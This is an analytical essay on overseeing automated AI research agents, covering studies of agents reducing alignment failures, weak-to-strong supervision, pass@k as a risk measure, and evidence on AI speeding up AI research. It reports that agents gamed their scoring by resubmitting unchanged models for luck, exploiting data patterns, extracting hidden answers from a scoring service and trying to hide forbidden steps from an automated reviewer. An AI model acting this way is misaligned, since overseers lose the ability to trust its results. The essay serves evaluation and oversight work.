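Some research agents exploit their scoring system even when their instructions forbid it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the trained models on public benchmarks.

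An AI monitor then searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and a second review confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise the score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to hide a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Resubmission was the only tactic that worked. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

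The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate evaluations or choose favourable runs. The same model, Opus 4.8, also reviewed the suspicious records, so it may have missed tricks for the same reasons that an agent thought them acceptable. Someone who oversees such a project should ask for people to read a sample of the records, including some that the monitor did not flag.

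### Pass@k as a measure of risk

If a result looks lucky, an overseer should ask for fresh attempts before anyone makes plans that depend on repeating it. It is harder to decide whether a lucky success should count as a dangerous ability, because a model can have a high pass@k but a low success rate on a single attempt.

The case against using pass@k is that it overstates reliability. If a company treats a dangerous task as within a model's ability because one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it may restrict useful models for little benefit.

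Pass@k matters because thousands of copies of a model may run. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to get its Navier–Stokes result. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and a person who wants to do harm may need only one. Safeguards, however, have to work every time, and a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 1,000 independent attempts.

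This argument assumes that the person can recognise the success. That is easy when the task is to break into a computer, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. It is much harder when only one of 1,000 designs for a physical device works, because the person would have to build and test about 500 of them, on average, to find it.

Reliability also affects risk, because failures can give an attacker away. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone who then stops the project. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 9% chance of succeeding before that happens, while a system that succeeds half the time has a 99% chance.

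A safety evaluation should report the success rate of a single attempt as well as pass@k, with *k* close to the number of attempts people could realistically make. It should also say how easily a user could recognise a success and how likely a failure is to be noticed. Very low success rates take many attempts to measure. For example, ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Chen and colleagues list better estimation of such rare risks as an open problem.

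### Missing failures and borrowed ideas

When someone may have reported results selectively, the first thing to request is the total number of attempts, ideally from a register. Details of failed attempts can be valuable training data, which gives companies a reason to keep them secret. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on chemists' unpublished failed reactions chose conditions for making new compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. An overseer may therefore find it easier to get a private right to inspect failures than to persuade a company to publish them.

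When a result comes from retrieval, the original source deserves credit, and overseers have reason to lower their estimate of what the system can do without such a source. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, followed an approach other researchers had published in 2023. The agents closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy without a survey of the literature and 29% with one, though each figure comes from a single run. These agents can usefully adapt known techniques, but their success is weaker evidence that they could deal with a failure nobody has written about.

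A result that turns out to be less original than it seemed isn't always less risky. If dangerous information is already public but hard to find or understand, a model that finds and explains it may help a malicious user as much as a model that works it out unaided.

Attribution can be difficult even when the company investigates. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for about a year on blowup in fluid equations, in a personal collaboration that used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, they posted results on two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent. Both statements could be true, because people can hear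 that an approach is working without reading anyone's prompts. To settle the matter, an overseer would need the access logs and dated records of why OpenAI chose the problem.

### Insight and sudden gains

A transferable idea can make related problems easier for every system that has access to it, including older models. A safety evaluation done before the idea was published may then be out of date, even though the model has not changed. When a result looks like an insight, evaluators should summarize the idea and repeat the relevant tests with the summary in the prompt. This matters most in fields such as cybersecurity, where solving some of the related problems can cause harm.

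Experts also have to understand the result before anyone can write a short description of it. This may take longer as AI systems produce less familiar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term "alien science" for a possible outcome in which people can no longer easily verify what the models propose. Anthropic says its researchers can still interpret what their agents have done and why. An overseer could treat the loss of this ability as a warning sign, even if the scores keep rising.

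### Claude agents as safety researchers

Anthropic's comment about alien science comes from an experiment that involved several of these explanations at once. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether Claude agents could make progress on a problem in AI safety. The problem is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To simulate this, a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters labeled training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model with 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

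The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It is 0 if the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 65% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total.

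The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 probably includes some luck that the agents selected for. Tests on other data are more informative:

- The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, after the researchers had adjusted its settings for the new data. The coding score was still twice that of the human baseline.
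- The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.
- In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, one method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic describes the method used in the production trial as the agents' most effective. According to the technical account, however, that method had reached 0.78 on the original task, so the trial apparently did not test the one that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's judgements was too simple, and they tried only one.

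The agents gamed the score in four ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. They exploited patterns in the data that gave away answers. They tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest. They used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden answers. On coding tasks, they ran the programs to see which ones were correct instead of learning from the weak teacher as intended. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

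Simple remedies did not work well. When Wen and colleagues closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Some methods that exploited patterns in the data passed a test on harder questions because the same patterns appeared there. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

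The best explanation of these results is a large search that found at least one partly transferable idea. People contributed by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did less well, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Anthropic suggests that a large number of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuitive sense of which ideas will work. If so, it expects the main difficulty in safety research to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

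### Safety research without an exact verifier

All of these scores depend on correct labels, which the researchers had and kept from the agents. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would not have such labels. If the agents were scored by human reviewers instead, the search would favour methods that look sound to the reviewers, whether or not the methods work.

Suppose an agent proposes a training method to make a model honest. The method might succeed, or it might teach the model to lie only when nobody can find out. An honest model and one that lies this way would do equally well on every question people can check, so repeating the tests or adding similar questions would not tell them apart. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, because flawed human judgement may miss their mistakes.

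Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and says most problems in the field are much less neat. It hopes better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to judge work that is hard to score. The methods would first have to transfer to that work, but the ones agents have developed so far did not always transfer even from chat to coding.

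Benchmarks and automated audits can replace an exact verifier for some known problems. In the August study, the agents' top methods improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten kinds of bad behaviour. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

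Chen and colleagues also ran a trial with a production model, which went better than the April trial. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. But the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit whose score Sonnet was trying to raise. A bad behaviour that nobody has thought to measure would not affect that score.

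### How much AI speeds up AI research

Claims that AI accelerates its own development raise the same questions as claims about single discoveries. A laboratory that uses AI may have better ideas, test more ideas of the same quality, or just produce more code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers wrote eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

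Kwa works at METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a personal analysis of the eightfold figure, Kwa argues that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the amount of code only up to a fixed limit. For example, if coding used to take half of everyone's time and each piece of research still needed as much code and other work as before, even instant coding could at most double output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the other work also became faster, or that people now write a lot of code that would not have been worth writing before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

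Surveys are not much better evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording, and earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

For METR's next study of Anthropic, its staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is a combined benchmark score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

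Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Because METR published the whole range, readers can see how much the estimate depends on choices that a less careful evaluator might have left out. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

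*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to more complicated work. Search also works best on tasks with clear answers. METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster where it can measure success, but weaker evidence that AI has become better at choosing what to study.

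Two further numbers would help to separate search from insight. One is the number of experiments the laboratory runs per useful improvement, which will rise sharply if AI mainly provides more search and should fall if it provides better ideas. The other is the share of improvements found on small models that still work on large ones.

The public cannot tell whether Anthropic has such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Unlike in ordinary selective reporting, an outside organisation saw the missing evidence and could tell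 readers that it existed.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in the public models alone. With only those models, one could still argue that there was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. That explanation is much less plausible once Anthropic's internal models are included. An overseer who sees only released products may therefore notice a change late.

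The way a company reports a measure can also hide how close the measure is to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

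METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An overseer should ask for the estimate and its range, because "not yet" could mean an estimate of 1.2 or 1.97.

### The cost of checking

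Most of these checks have to be done by the same few experts, whose time is limited. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a scientific field and access to papers and computing tools, but did not suggest any ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

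Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. If a researcher spent 15 minutes reading each of the 1,601 methods, the work would take about 400 hours and cost about $60,000.

It therefore makes sense to start with checks that need little expert time. A harness can count attempts and record which pages an agent opened. Fresh attempts use computing time, as do transfer tests that a program can score. Experts can then concentrate on the results that pass these checks and somebody wants to rely on. Chen and colleagues made the experts' work easier by requiring a short paper on each method before training. They locked the text before anyone saw the score, so an agent could not invent a better explanation afterwards.

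An opposing view is that experts should check only whether a result is correct, not how it arose. Tracing the origin of one proof takes time they could spend checking another. The most convenient evidence of a result's origin, the model's own written reasoning, is also unreliable.

This view is right when the only decision is whether to accept a correctly stated, formally checked theorem. But most oversight decisions concern the system, such as whether to release it, let it run a laboratory unattended or use its safety methods on the next model. For these, a correct result may not be enough. The method in Anthropic's production trial did score 0.78 on the original task, but it produced no detectable improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.
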